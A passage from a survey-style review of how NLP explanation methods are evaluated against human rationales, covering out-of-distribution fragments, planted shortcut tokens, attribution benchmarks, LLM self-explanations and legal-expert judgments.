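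Many researchers have worried about scoring explanations on such fragments, usually because they can't tell whether a prediction changed because the text lost information or because it became strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) consider this complaint inadequate in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance*. They point out that, for one particular trained model, the prediction clearly changed because someone replaced some words. A model trained on such fragments might have reacted differently, but it would be a different model.

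Hase and colleagues' own objection is that explanations based on a model's outputs for texts unlike its training data are "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that give people a different kind of information from the kind they expect. If a word is called important, most people will assume that the model learned from its training data to treat that word as evidence. But a model learns little from its training data about how to handle texts unlike those it was trained on, so its output for them depends more on its designers' choices and on the random numbers that set its weights before training.

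They illustrate this with a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with BERT's blank symbol and sees how much the prediction changes. The blank never occurred in the sentiment training, so that training didn't teach the model what to predict for it, yet every importance score depends on that prediction.

To remedy this, they also train on fragments. For each training text, they add a copy that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words and has the same label. This lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets, but improved accuracy on fragments by up to 22.9 points.

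Training on fragments also changed the scores of explanations. Hase and colleagues tested random search, which tries many random selections of words and keeps the one with the best score. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles, its comprehensiveness was 55.8 percentage points for ordinary models and 31.6 for models trained on fragments. On SNLI, the sentence pairs behind e-SNLI, its sufficiency on ERASER's scale, where lower is better, was −1.5 points for ordinary models and 15.4 for models trained on fragments. The negative score means that ordinary models were slightly more confident with a few selected words than with the full text. Hase and colleagues explain that it is easier to find fragments that make an ordinary model extremely confident. A human highlight could score poorly compared with a selection found this way, even if nobody would accept the selected words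 as evidence.

The method of hiding words also affects accuracy. Hase and colleagues removed random words from texts and found that ordinary RoBERTa models lost up to 4.7 points more accuracy on SST-2 when the words were deleted than when the model was prevented from attending to them. For ordinary BERT models, replacing words with the blank symbol was one of the two best options. In *What to Learn, and How*, which kept only the human rationales, BERT was instead more accurate with deletion than with blanks on all three datasets. In both studies, the choice mattered much less after the models had trained on reduced texts.

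### What the objection leaves of the 2020 results

Carton and colleagues' main scores come from models trained only on full texts, so the objection applies to them directly. We can't read RoBERTa's comprehensiveness of 0.3 to 0.5 as the share of its evidence that people found, because some of the drop may come from how one trained copy of RoBERTa treats broken sentences. The objection probably matters least on FEVER and MultiRC, where annotators marked whole sentences and the rationales still read like ordinary text, and most on e-SNLI, where annotators marked separate words.

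However, the objection doesn't show that human rationales would do well in a fairer test. On SST and WikiAttack, accuracy on the rationales didn't exceed accuracy on full texts even after RoBERTa had trained on rationales, so unfamiliar input is unlikely to be the whole problem. The WikiAttack result is weaker evidence because the dataset has few highlighted comments to train on. The missing album title and the overlooked insult are also gaps in the annotation, which a reader can check without running a model.

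We can't assume that a human rationale contains what a given model needs, or everything it uses. How often human rationales fall short is much less certain. Hase and colleagues scored attribution and search methods, not human highlights. Testing human highlights on their fragment-trained models would be useful next, because a model wouldn't learn the annotators' habits from random fragments, so label leakage would be less of a concern.

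### Tests on later models

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, repeated the sufficiency test with BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo models of 110 to 160 million parameters. They didn't test comprehensiveness. Their six datasets included SST, HateXplain and e-SNLI. Results for the same human rationales varied by model. On ERASER's scale, where lower is better, BERT's scores were positive overall, meaning it generally lost confidence when it had only the rationale, while ModernBERT's were negative overall, meaning it generally gained confidence. Deleting the other words gave similar scores to masking them.

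Kamp and colleagues found that high sufficiency scores often went with correct predictions, although they had expected low scores to identify rationales that help a model classify correctly. On one dataset, a version of BERT trained to attend to the human rationales correctly classified 95% of the texts in the top tenth of scores and 33% of those in the bottom tenth. The researchers concluded that sufficiency reflects the effect of the surrounding text, and renamed it "contextual impact".

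Some of this pattern follows from the arithmetic. The example in their paper uses the probability of the correct label. That probability can fall by more than 0.5 only if it started above 0.5, so a model choosing between two labels must have been right about the full text. Likewise, it can rise by more than 0.5 only if the model was wrong. Their more general point still holds, because the score is the difference between two predictions, one of which depends on all the words the annotator left unmarked. In one SST sentence, for instance, the model was more confident of the positive label when given only "the greatest family-oriented" than when given the whole sentence.

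On HateXplain, all four models had better sufficiency scores for rationales that included every word any annotator marked than for rationales that included only the words all annotators marked. Kamp and colleagues take this as a sign that the disputed words are useful. But the combined rationales are also longer, so they keep more of the original text.

Elbakian and Carton (2025) ran the closest test with large language models in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*. They gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro a few worked examples and then 300 texts from each of five datasets. They measured accuracy instead of changes in probability, so their results aren't strictly sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy.

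| Dataset | Full text | Human evidence only | Human evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC (questions about passages) | 0.893 | 0.827 | 0.663 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.633 |
| WikiAttack (personal attacks) | 0.777 | 0.917 | 0.533 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 0.809 | 0.920 | 0.721 |
| HealthFC (health claims) | 0.733 | 0.850 | 0.677 |

On four of the five datasets, GPT-4 was more accurate with only the human rationale than with the full text. The exception was MultiRC, where BERT and RoBERTa had done better with the rationale alone. Removing the rationale lowered GPT-4's accuracy on all five datasets. Gemini's accuracy changed in the same direction as GPT-4's on every dataset.

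These results are more favourable to human rationales than those of the 2020 study, but accuracy can mislead here too. WikiAttack has highlights only for comments that contain an attack, so the absence of evidence could reveal the label. Deleting the insult from a comment also makes "no attack" a sensible answer, but the test counts it as wrong. In the medical trials, GPT-4 was still right 72% of the time without the marked evidence. This may be because the articles report the same finding in several places. Elbakian and Carton found that the most common reason the models missed human-marked evidence was that the text contained other, redundant evidence.

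GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the four small models in Kamp and colleagues' study were all released before 2025. No one appears to have published a repeat of the 2020 tests with a language model released in 2025 or 2026.

Such a test will have to allow for what these models learned in training. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, asked three commercial models to label facts about people using only a short text, and to say when the text didn't contain the answer. Some texts gave a famous person's name but nothing about their work. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave the person's real occupation 17 percentage points more often when the text used the real name than when it used a made-up one. Similarly, a model that learned the release date of *No Way Out* in training could judge the FEVER claim correctly after a researcher had deleted all the evidence. Comprehensiveness would then be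 low even if the annotator had marked everything relevant in the text. Replacing the names with a placeholder removed the effect in Wang and Song's experiment, and could also help in tests of human rationales when the task doesn't depend on the names.

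## What should a faithful explanation show when the model relies on a shortcut?

If a classifier relies on a shortcut, a faithful explanation has to mark the shortcut. Human annotators highlight what justifies the label, so they leave shortcuts out. A faithful explanation will therefore match the human rationale poorly.

Suppose a stray code, "#1", appears in many of the positive film reviews in a classifier's training data and in none of the negative ones. The classifier learns to label any review containing "#1" as positive, including "The plot drags but the lead actress is absolutely superb. #1". Person A highlighted "absolutely superb" in this review. An explanation that marks only "#1" therefore has a token F1 of 0 against A's highlight. One that marks "absolutely superb" scores 1 even though it is false, since the classifier would still label the review positive if that phrase were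 "absolutely dreadful".

The false explanation is also more harmful. A developer who sees "#1" marked can clean the training data, while one who sees "absolutely superb" marked will probably think the classifier works.

### Two questions behind one score

How well an explanation matches a human rationale depends on whether the model used the same evidence people use and whether the explanation shows what the model used.

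| | Explanation marks what the model used | Explanation marks something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Model used the human evidence** | High match, faithful | Low match, unfaithful |
| **Model used a shortcut** | Low match, faithful | High match if it marks the human evidence, otherwise low; unfaithful either way |

A high score for agreement with human rationales can come from a sound model with a faithful explanation or from a flawed model with a false one. A low score can come from any combination except a sound model with a faithful explanation. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes the same problem for images and calls it confirmation bias. If an attribution method highlights the object in a picture, people tend to conclude that the network used the object, even if it used something else.

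Language models that explain themselves in words can produce convincing but false explanations too. *NeuroFaith* (2025) compares these explanations with what researchers can decode from a model's internal states. In one case, the model correctly answered "Germany" to a two-step question and correctly named Wim Wenders as the intermediate step, but the researchers couldn't find that step in the decoded states. They call this an "explainer parrot". The model may still have used the step in a form that their decoding missed.

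### Why people can't judge faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement should play no part in tests of faithfulness. People don't know how the model reached its prediction, and if they did, they wouldn't need an explanation. For the same reason, annotators can't supply the correct explanations to test against. Asking them whether an explanation looks right measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

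Jacovi and Goldberg also object to tests that rely on human gold labels, because researchers need to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. If "#1" appears in a review that calls a film dreadful, the classifier will answer "positive". An annotator who justifies the correct label will highlight "dreadful", which is evidence for an answer the classifier didn't give.

Researchers also cannot establish faithfulness by showing that explanations help people. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights contain no information about how the model works.

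Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario" in this situation.

Jacovi and Goldberg's argument applies to models whose workings nobody knows. It doesn't rule out training a model so that researchers know at least part of the evidence it uses. They also don't expect any method to be perfectly faithful. They ask for graded measures that would let users judge when a method is faithful enough for a particular task.

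### What a mismatch proves

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, concede that comparing explanations with human highlights has some value, because many attribution methods use no human annotations, so a resemblance to human highlights can reflect what the model does. This is fair, but a method that favoured emotive words regardless of what the model did would also resemble human highlights. Ju and colleagues deny that a mismatch counts against a method, and they reject human highlights as a basis for scoring methods.

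They support this with an experiment on RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts. They trained BERT with the questions included, and it answered 65.7% correctly. They then replaced every question with an empty string. The model kept its answer 64.0% of the time overall, and 68.4% of the time when that answer had been correct. It must have answered at least about 45% of the questions correctly without seeing them, whereas guessing among four options would give 25%.

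A person can't sensibly answer a question without reading it, so a faithful explanation of this model could look very different from a human one. However, the experiment doesn't prove that the model ignored the questions when it had them. It may have used them, then relied on other cues when they were removed.

Ju and colleagues are just as critical of the usual alternative, altering the words that a method ranks highly and measuring how far the prediction moves. They compared three attribution methods on SST-2 and could make any of them score best by changing how the test altered words. Deleting words favoured leave-one-out, which scores words by deleting them. Replacing words with likely alternatives favoured Marg, which scores words using such alternatives. Covering words with a padding symbol favoured HEDGE, which also uses padding. Ju and colleagues conclude that these tests measure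 how similar two attribution methods are, and that nobody has shown either method to be faithful.

### Planting the evidence

Researchers can avoid both problems by planting a shortcut and confirming that the model uses it. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with SST-2, a set of longer film reviews from IMDB, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They enlarged each dataset by 20% with texts into which they had inserted new tokens. These tokens determined the label regardless of what the text said, following one of three rules:

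- **Single token:** "#0" or "#1" gives the label.
- **Token in context:** "#0" or "#1" gives the label only if a third special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens appear, and whichever comes first gives the label.

The team then checked that the models had learned the rules. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, models trained on the enlarged data were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data were 50% accurate, no better than chance. Only the inserted tokens could explain the difference. Average accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at those results would hardly have noticed the shortcut.

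For each explanation, Bastings and colleagues took as many top-ranked tokens as the shortcut contained and calculated precision, the share of those tokens that belonged to the shortcut. The table gives the lowest and highest average precision across the nine combinations of dataset and rule. For Integrated Gradients and LIME, it shows one of the better settings for each model.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
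|---|---|---|
| Gradient, overall size (L2) | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

The first two rows score words using the same gradients, which have one value for each number in a word's representation. Scoring by the overall size of these values found nearly every planted token in BERT, while scoring by their mean missed more than half, perhaps because positive and negative values cancel out. The version that worked better for BERT often did poorly for the LSTM. Each model was trained only once, so small differences may not appear in another run.

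Scoring against human highlights would have misjudged the best explanations in this test. No annotator would highlight "#1" as a reason for calling a review positive, so an explanation consisting only of the planted tokens would have scored 0.

### Making sure the model needs the planted feature

A model may ignore a planted feature if the original text or image already predicts the label. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021, *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*) found this problem in an earlier benchmark in which dogs and birds always appeared against different backgrounds. A model trained on it was highly accurate whether it saw only the animal or only the background, so a correct explanation would not necessarily mark the background. They make a similar criticism of *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019).

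One team weakens the original evidence so that they can tell when a model uses a planted shortcut. In a task with two labels, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A model that uses only the original features can then expect an accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. At r = 0.5 the labels are random and this limit is 50%. The team then adds a feature that depends on the new labels. A model that clearly exceeds the limit on enough test examples must be using that feature.

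In one experiment, researchers gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A model with an attention mechanism reached over 97% accuracy, which it could achieve only by using the articles. Yet the articles received 8.6% of its attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. Their average share of attention over 11 training runs was 10.3%. An annotator couldn't have produced a useful gold rationale for these reviews, because the labels had nothing to do with what the reviewers thought of the beer.

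Zhou and colleagues also tested models that first select words and then classify the text from those words alone. These models found the articles almost perfectly in the first experiment. In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review predicted the label. The models then often selected useless articles from the other half and sometimes missed useful ones. Classifying from the selected words alone guarantees that the prediction depends on those words as a group, but some of them may not influence it.

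For images, the team randomly labeled photographs of similar-looking birds and altered those with a given label by blurring them, adding a watermark or making one of three other changes. It then trained 100 models on such photographs. In the 70% of runs that exceeded 95% accuracy, none of the five attribution methods consistently put nearly all the importance on the altered region. SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the features, did best, giving on average 69% of the importance to regions covering 40% of the image.

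### Known evidence and missing evidence

Later benchmarks differ in how firmly they establish what the model used. *GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) contains female, male and non-binary versions of 1,610 sentences, such as "She loves to spend time with her favorite cat." A classifier has to identify the version, and only the altered words can help. The team criticises ERASER's human rationales because the words people mark may have no statistical connection with the label.

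When Wilming and colleagues altered only the words for each sentence's subject, most of the attribution methods they applied to BERT put less than a quarter of the importance on those words. The methods did much better on a small model trained only on the new sentences. The team attributes the gap partly to gender stereotypes that BERT had learned from earlier training. If BERT links kitchens with women, an explanation that marks "kitchen" may be accurate. The altered words should determine the label, but BERT may have relied on others, so a low score is ambiguous in the same way as a low match with human highlights.

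A trained model may not follow the rule in its data, so *XAI-Units* (2025) builds its models by hand. The drawback is that these models may behave differently from the trained models people want to explain.

Researchers can also test whether explanations report shortcuts the model never learned. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) adds a meaningless word such as "peach" to 95% of the positive sentences in the test data, but not to the training data. The model had no chance to learn that the word goes with the positive label, so a faithful explanation should not present "peach" as learned evidence.

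Evidence is harder to find when it is the absence of something. In the bird experiments, the attribution methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, although a model can use either to choose a label. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) found a similar gap when scoring features inside a language model instead of words. Attribution methods scored 0.792 at identifying sentiment that the researchers had inserted into a text and 0.520 at identifying sentiment that they had deleted, where 0.5 is chance. Human highlights can't mark missing evidence, as the empty rationales for harmless Wikipedia comments showed.

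### Must an accurate model use human evidence?

A defender of human rationales could reply that shortcuts are exceptions. On this view, an accurate classifier must use real evidence most of the time, so scoring explanations by how well they match human highlights should be fair on average, even if it misleads on some texts.

Averaging scores over many reviews doesn't correct for a shortcut, because the shortcut lowers only the scores of methods that report it. Suppose a classifier uses the human evidence in 800 of 1,000 reviews and "#1" in the other 200. A perfectly faithful method would average 0.80. A program that ignores the classifier and picks words from a list of emotive adjectives might match people in 900 reviews and average 0.90, and it would still rank higher if more reviews of the same kind were added.

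High accuracy supports the reply only if the classifier couldn't have achieved it without the human evidence. Suppose no model could exceed an accuracy of q without that evidence, and the classifier reaches p. Then at least p − q of its predictions must depend on the evidence. If p is 95% and q is 90%, that is only 5 predictions in 100. GPT-4's accuracy on the medical trials fell only from 80.9% to 72.1% without the marked evidence. Since q is therefore at least 72.1%, GPT-4's accuracy can't prove that it used the human evidence in more than 9 trials in 100, though it may have used it far more often.

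The reply is much stronger for data like the gendered sentences. Without the altered words, the versions of a sentence are identical and a model can only guess. The trained BERT models were more than 98% accurate when all the gendered words varied, so they must have relied heavily on those words. But a model may need only one of several altered words, so Wilming and colleagues use a score that doesn't penalise an explanation for leaving some of them out.

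With ordinary data, researchers can get closer to these conditions by removing known shortcuts and testing the classifier on texts where the shortcut points to the wrong label. A new test set drawn from the same source as the training data isn't enough, because it will usually contain the same shortcuts. Training on human rationales can also reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts, according to studies that Herrewijnen and colleagues cite.

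Clean data may not prevent shortcuts in models that select their own rationales. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) warns that the selection itself can create one. For example, the part of the model that selects words could pick a comma from every positive review and a full stop from every negative one. The part that predicts the label could then learn to do so from the punctuation, even though commas are equally common in both kinds of review.

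Sufficiency scores depend partly on a model's confidence, so the low scores that Carton and colleagues found for RoBERTa don't prove that accurate models avoid the evidence human annotators marked.

### Are planted shortcuts too easy?

Planted tokens such as "#1" differ from most natural shortcuts because they are new to the model, always give the right label and have no meaning of their own. A natural shortcut is more likely to be a familiar word that predicts the label some of the time and works alongside real evidence. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that other shortcuts might give different results. They studied only shortcuts made of particular words, because highlighting words is a poor way to show that a model relies on, say, how many words two sentences share.

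A method's success on planted tokens is limited evidence that it will find other shortcuts. Gradient times input found every single-token shortcut in the LSTM, but its precision on the IMDB reviews fell to 0.35 when the rule needed a second token. Failure is more informative, because if a method can't find the only feature that predicts the label, there is little reason to trust it to find a subtler one.

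More realistic tests make the correct answer less certain. Zhou and colleagues repeated their image experiments with r between 0.5 and 1. As r rose, the birds themselves became more useful to the classifier. They calculated the correct division of credit using Shapley values, a standard rule for sharing credit among contributors. For a nearly perfect classifier, the planted feature should get at least 1.5 − r of the credit, which is all of it at r = 0.5 and at least 70% at r = 0.8. At r = 1, where the labels are unchanged, any share from half to all would be acceptable. SHAP's scores for watermarks fell as r rose, as expected, but its scores for the other alterations didn't.

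*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* criticises earlier tests for using only extreme cases and instead inserts actors' names into film reviews. The researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, on reviews of which about 0.3% contained the inserted name of either an actor who appeared only in positive reviews or one who appeared only in negative reviews. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original names to 54% with the "negative" actor's name, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% with the "positive" actor's name.

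GPT-2 still classified more than half of the positive reviews correctly despite the misleading name, so it was still using the rest of the text. A faithful explanation would often have to mark both the name and some of the words that people highlight, so it would partly match a human rationale. The researchers also traced the name's influence to a few attention heads, components that move information between words. Switching these off cut the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6.

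The team then tested whether attribution methods scored the planted names higher than random names. LIME and a new method based on attention heads did better than Integrated Gradients. The new method had an advantage because the team designed it after studying how GPT-2 processed these same names.

Researchers can also look for shortcuts that nobody planted. *UNMASK* (2026) first screens a cue using texts that contain it but don't have its usual label. For example, if reviews that mention a certain director are mostly negative, the test uses the positive ones that mention him. A classifier that relies on his name will wrongly label these negative more often than it labels comparison texts without the name negative. Cues that pass go on to a second test, which uses altered versions of the texts. Researchers could check whether attribution methods mark the cues that pass both tests, but they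 would still have to think of each cue, or find it with another method, before testing it.

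## Do the explanations that best match people also best track the model?

When a classifier relies on a shortcut, a faithful explanation matches human rationales poorly. Several studies have measured both qualities on ordinary data to see whether they still go together. In most of these studies, methods that match human rationales well also tend to do well on tests of faithfulness. The two rankings agree only roughly, and sometimes differ on the top methods. They agree partly because both measures reward finding the words that justify the label.

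### Nine methods and three types of model

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) made an early comparison of this kind in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They tested nine word-scoring methods on e-SNLI, the film reviews and a set of tweets labelled for sentiment. For each dataset, they trained BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional neural network (CNN), which detects informative sequences of a few words. They trained each model five times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

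They measured plausibility with mean average precision, where higher is better. For faithfulness, they masked the 10% of words that a method ranked highest, then 20%, and so on up to the whole text, and recorded how well the model classified the texts at each step. The faithfulness score is the area under the curve of performance against the share of words masked. Lower is better, because performance should drop early if the method ranks the words the model relies on highest.

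The table gives some of the results for BERT. The "L2" methods score a word by the overall size of its gradient values, and the "mean" method scores it by their average.

| Method | e-SNLI: match with people | e-SNLI: faithfulness (lower is better) | Film reviews: match with people | Film reviews: faithfulness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, L2 | 0.624 | 37.05 | 0.193 | 50.22 |
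| Gradient, L2 | 0.615 | 38.01 | 0.188 | 49.05 |
| Occlusion | 0.537 | 55.24 | 0.091 | 69.00 |
| LIME | 0.465 | 48.14 | 0.127 | 59.04 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.356 | 56.98 | 0.118 | 64.47 |
| Random scores | 0.297 | 56.05 | 0.079 | 49.26 |

On e-SNLI, the same method ranks first for both agreement with people and faithfulness to the model. The rank correlation between the two measures (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones), calculated from the published scores, is roughly 0.6 to 0.9 in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and model. The exception is the CNN on film reviews, at about 0.1, where LIME matched people best but four gradient methods were more faithful.

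Most of the agreement comes from the gap between strong and weak methods. For BERT on e-SNLI, the same four methods lead on both measures, but their scores differ by only 0.01 on match with people and about one point on faithfulness. Human rationales could help a researcher rule out the weak methods but would be little help in choosing among the four strong ones.

A good match with people also doesn't guarantee a good faithfulness score. On the film reviews, gradient times input (L2) matched people more than twice as well as random scores, but was no more faithful. None of the nine methods clearly beat random scores on faithfulness for these reviews. The gradient methods' faithfulness varied by about nine points between training runs, so the test may have been too noisy to show a difference.

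Atanasova and colleagues concluded that faithfulness and agreement with people are separate properties, because the models with the most faithful explanations didn't always have the explanations closest to people's. On e-SNLI, for example, gradient times input (L2) was more faithful for the CNN than for BERT (an area under the curve of 31.55 against 37.05, where lower is better) but matched people less well (0.580 against 0.624). However, the CNN was also less accurate, so its curve started lower and would have had a smaller area even if the explanations were equally faithful. Comparing methods on one model avoids this problem.

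The study also applied the methods to models with random weights. For BERT on the film reviews, the match between gradient times input (L2) and the human rationales fell from 0.193 with trained weights to 0.079 with random weights, the level of random scores. For the LSTM it barely changed, from 0.110 to 0.107. The trained LSTM classified these reviews poorly, but its explanations still matched people better than random scores did. Explanations can therefore match people better than random scores do even when the model has learned nothing from the labels.

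### Asking language models for their own highlights

Researchers can ask a large language model to list the words that decided its answer. This list, called a self-explanation, requires no access to the model's internal calculations. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared self-explanations with attribution methods in three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral). The tasks were e-SNLI, FEVER and MedicalBios, a set of short biographies that the model sorts by medical occupation.

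In the main comparison, each method was meant to return as many words as people had marked. The team calculated token F1 against the human rationale, then masked the words the method had returned and counted how often the model's answer changed. A higher "flip rate" should mean a more faithful explanation. The two scores don't always describe the same explanation, because the team explained the correct label when measuring the match with people and the model's predicted label when measuring the flip rate.

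At first the flip test didn't work on e-SNLI and FEVER. Masking every word of the input changed fewer than 2% of the answers from Llama 2 and Mistral, so no explanation could have looked faithful. These models gave mostly the same answer whatever the input. Llama 2 answered "entailment" for more than 80% of the e-SNLI pairs. Fayyaz and colleagues therefore trained the models further on labelled examples, which made them much more accurate on these two datasets. The table shows the results for Llama 3 after this training.

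| Words masked | e-SNLI: token F1 | e-SNLI: flips | FEVER: token F1 | FEVER: flips | MedicalBios: token F1 | MedicalBios: flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation | 0.30 | 22% | 0.33 | 11% | 0.60 | 16% |
| Attention | 0.29 | 30% | 0.35 | 11% | 0.30 | 11% |
| Gradient | 0.45 | 45% | 0.36 | 12% | 0.42 | 15% |
| Gradient times input | 0.49 | 46% | 0.36 | 14% | 0.47 | 19% |
| Random words | 0.27 | 28% | 0.34 | 9% | 0.22 | 1% |
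| Human rationale | 1 | 51% | 1 | 18% | 1 | 22% |

On e-SNLI and FEVER, a gradient method both matched people best and had the highest flip rate in each of the three models. On MedicalBios, different methods came first on the two measures in all three models. Llama 3's self-explanations matched people much better than gradient times input did, but masking them flipped slightly fewer answers. That difference amounts to about three biographies, and Mistral's to only one, so the evidence that the rankings really diverge on MedicalBios is thin.

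Self-explanations did especially badly on FEVER, where after training all three models' self-explanations matched people less well than the same number of random words. As the models became more accurate on FEVER, gradient times input moved closer to the human rationales, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.97. Self-explanations showed no consistent trend with training, and the F1 of Llama 3's self-explanations on e-SNLI fell from 0.43 to 0.30. The models may have learned to use more of the evidence people use without getting better at listing it.

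In the bottom row of the table, masking the human rationale flipped at least as many answers as masking any method's words in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, although the annotators knew nothing about these models. An example from e-SNLI shows why. The first sentence mentions five children playing soccer, the second says there are ten children playing, and the annotators marked "five" and "ten". With both numbers masked, the sentences no longer contradict each other, so a model that reads them properly should change its answer. On data like this, a method does well on both the flip test and agreement with human rationales by finding the evidence for the label, so it isn't surprising that the two measures rank methods similarly.

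### A more favourable result for self-explanations

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, studied Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. For the sentiment and forced labour tasks, they requested a self-explanation only when the model had answered correctly. Kappa between the self-explanations and the human rationales was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 on English sentences from film reviews. It ranged from 0.12 to 0.48 on news articles that the models checked for signs of forced labour, and from 0.12 to 0.24 on claims about climate change. The climate claims were hard for people too, with an average kappa of 0.36 between annotators.

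For the film reviews and news articles, they also tested faithfulness by masking words step by step and measuring how far the probability of the right answer fell relative to the wrong one. They compared self-explanations and human rationales with two attribution methods, gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the model's output score back through its layers and divides it among the input tokens.

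Self-explanations were at least as faithful overall as human rationales, and both did better than LRP at finding the first few important words. LRP often gave its highest scores to formatting tokens, such as the marker that opens the model's input. On the news articles, common words such as "the" made up 12% to 25% of the most influential words in the attribution rationales, compared with 34% to 39% for people and 35% to 38% for self-explanations. The explanations that looked more like people's again did better when their words were masked.

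However, the test favoured self-explanations. A self-explanation is an unordered set of words, so Brandl and Eberle ordered the words by searching on the model itself, masking at each step whichever remaining words lowered the probability most. They ordered the human rationales the same way, but for LRP they used its own ranking. Masking the words of a self-explanation in random order had a weaker effect. A fairer comparison would take as many of LRP's top words as the self-explanation contains and order them with the same search.

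The two studies therefore disagree about whether self-explanations or attribution methods are more faithful, and differences in how they masked words could account for this. Neither can show that a model's explanation draws on the process that produced its decision. The model could instead reread the text and pick out evidence as an outside annotator would, which could also score well, since human rationales do well on the same tests. To test for this, researchers would need cases where the model relies on something no reader would guess, such as a planted token, and check whether its explanation lists that token.

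### Faithfulness scores and legal experts

Namazov and colleagues tested whether explanations that score well for faithfulness also satisfy a lawyer. They trained LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT for legal text, to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. It reached an F1 of 0.77 on a balanced set of cases. They explained its predictions with MaRC, the input-mask method by Brinner and Zarrieß, and with ISR, which chooses among the outputs of seven scoring methods for each text.

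MaRC had a normalised sufficiency of 0.61 and a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.78, compared with 0.28 and 0.62 for ISR and 0.25 and 0.45 for random highlights. These results partly follow from how the methods work. MaRC searches for a mask that keeps the model's confidence high on the highlighted words and low on the rest, so it optimises almost exactly what the two scores measure. ISR selects the highlights whose removal changes the prediction most, which should raise its comprehensiveness, but there is no particular reason for this to raise its sufficiency.

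The legal expert who judged the human highlights from ten cases also judged the two methods' highlights from those cases, again without the surrounding text. The expert found that the highlights neither supported a violation nor gave enough information to establish one in nine of the ten cases for ISR and seven for MaRC. Many highlights were fragments such as "stated that, based", and the expert called ISR's highlights for one property dispute "random words". Four experts had judged each fragment separately in an earlier round with five other cases. By majority vote, they found that only 13 of 159 fragments from MaRC and 8 of 170 from ISR supported the outcome.

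Expert judgment and the normalised scores both rank MaRC above the other method. A researcher who reported only this ranking would conclude that faithfulness and plausibility agree, even though most of the highlights from both methods failed expert review.

Namazov and colleagues conclude that the model's reasons differ substantially from those of legal experts, but broken text may explain some of the difference. The expert who was shown the automatic highlights noted that they sometimes stopped just before or after a critical term, so a method could have found the right part of the judgment and still produced something unreadable. The first expert, whose highlights served as the human comparison, marked whole paragraphs or long unbroken passages. Extending each automatic highlight to the full sentence before showing it to the expert would help determine whether a method chose the wrong evidence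 or cut the right passage badly.

Expert judgements are expensive, so the team tested whether language models could replace them. Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Gemma 2 judged the same 30 sets of highlights as the expert, ten each from MaRC, ISR and the first expert. On sufficiency, kappa with the expert was 0.40 for Llama, 0.22 for Mixtral and −0.03 for Gemma. Llama's figure is very uncertain because there were so few documents (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.71). Showing the models four of the expert's assessments raised Gemma's kappa to 0.20 but lowered Llama's to 0.30.

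The language models sometimes agreed with each other much more than with the expert. When the team polished the wording of the example assessments, Mixtral and Gemma had a kappa of 0.87 with each other on sufficiency but only about 0.2 with the expert. Trusting the consensus of several such judges would have hidden this disagreement with the expert. All three models came out before 2025, and newer ones may do better.

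### Training models to match people

A developer who wants more plausible explanations can train a model on human rationales. Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, compared two CNNs on the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had highlighted. Both networks classified a review using a weighted sum of its sentences' numerical representations. One learned from human rationales to predict the probability that a person would mark each sentence, and used that probability as the sentence's weight. The other learned its weights from the labels alone. Each network's explanation was the three sentences with the largest weights.

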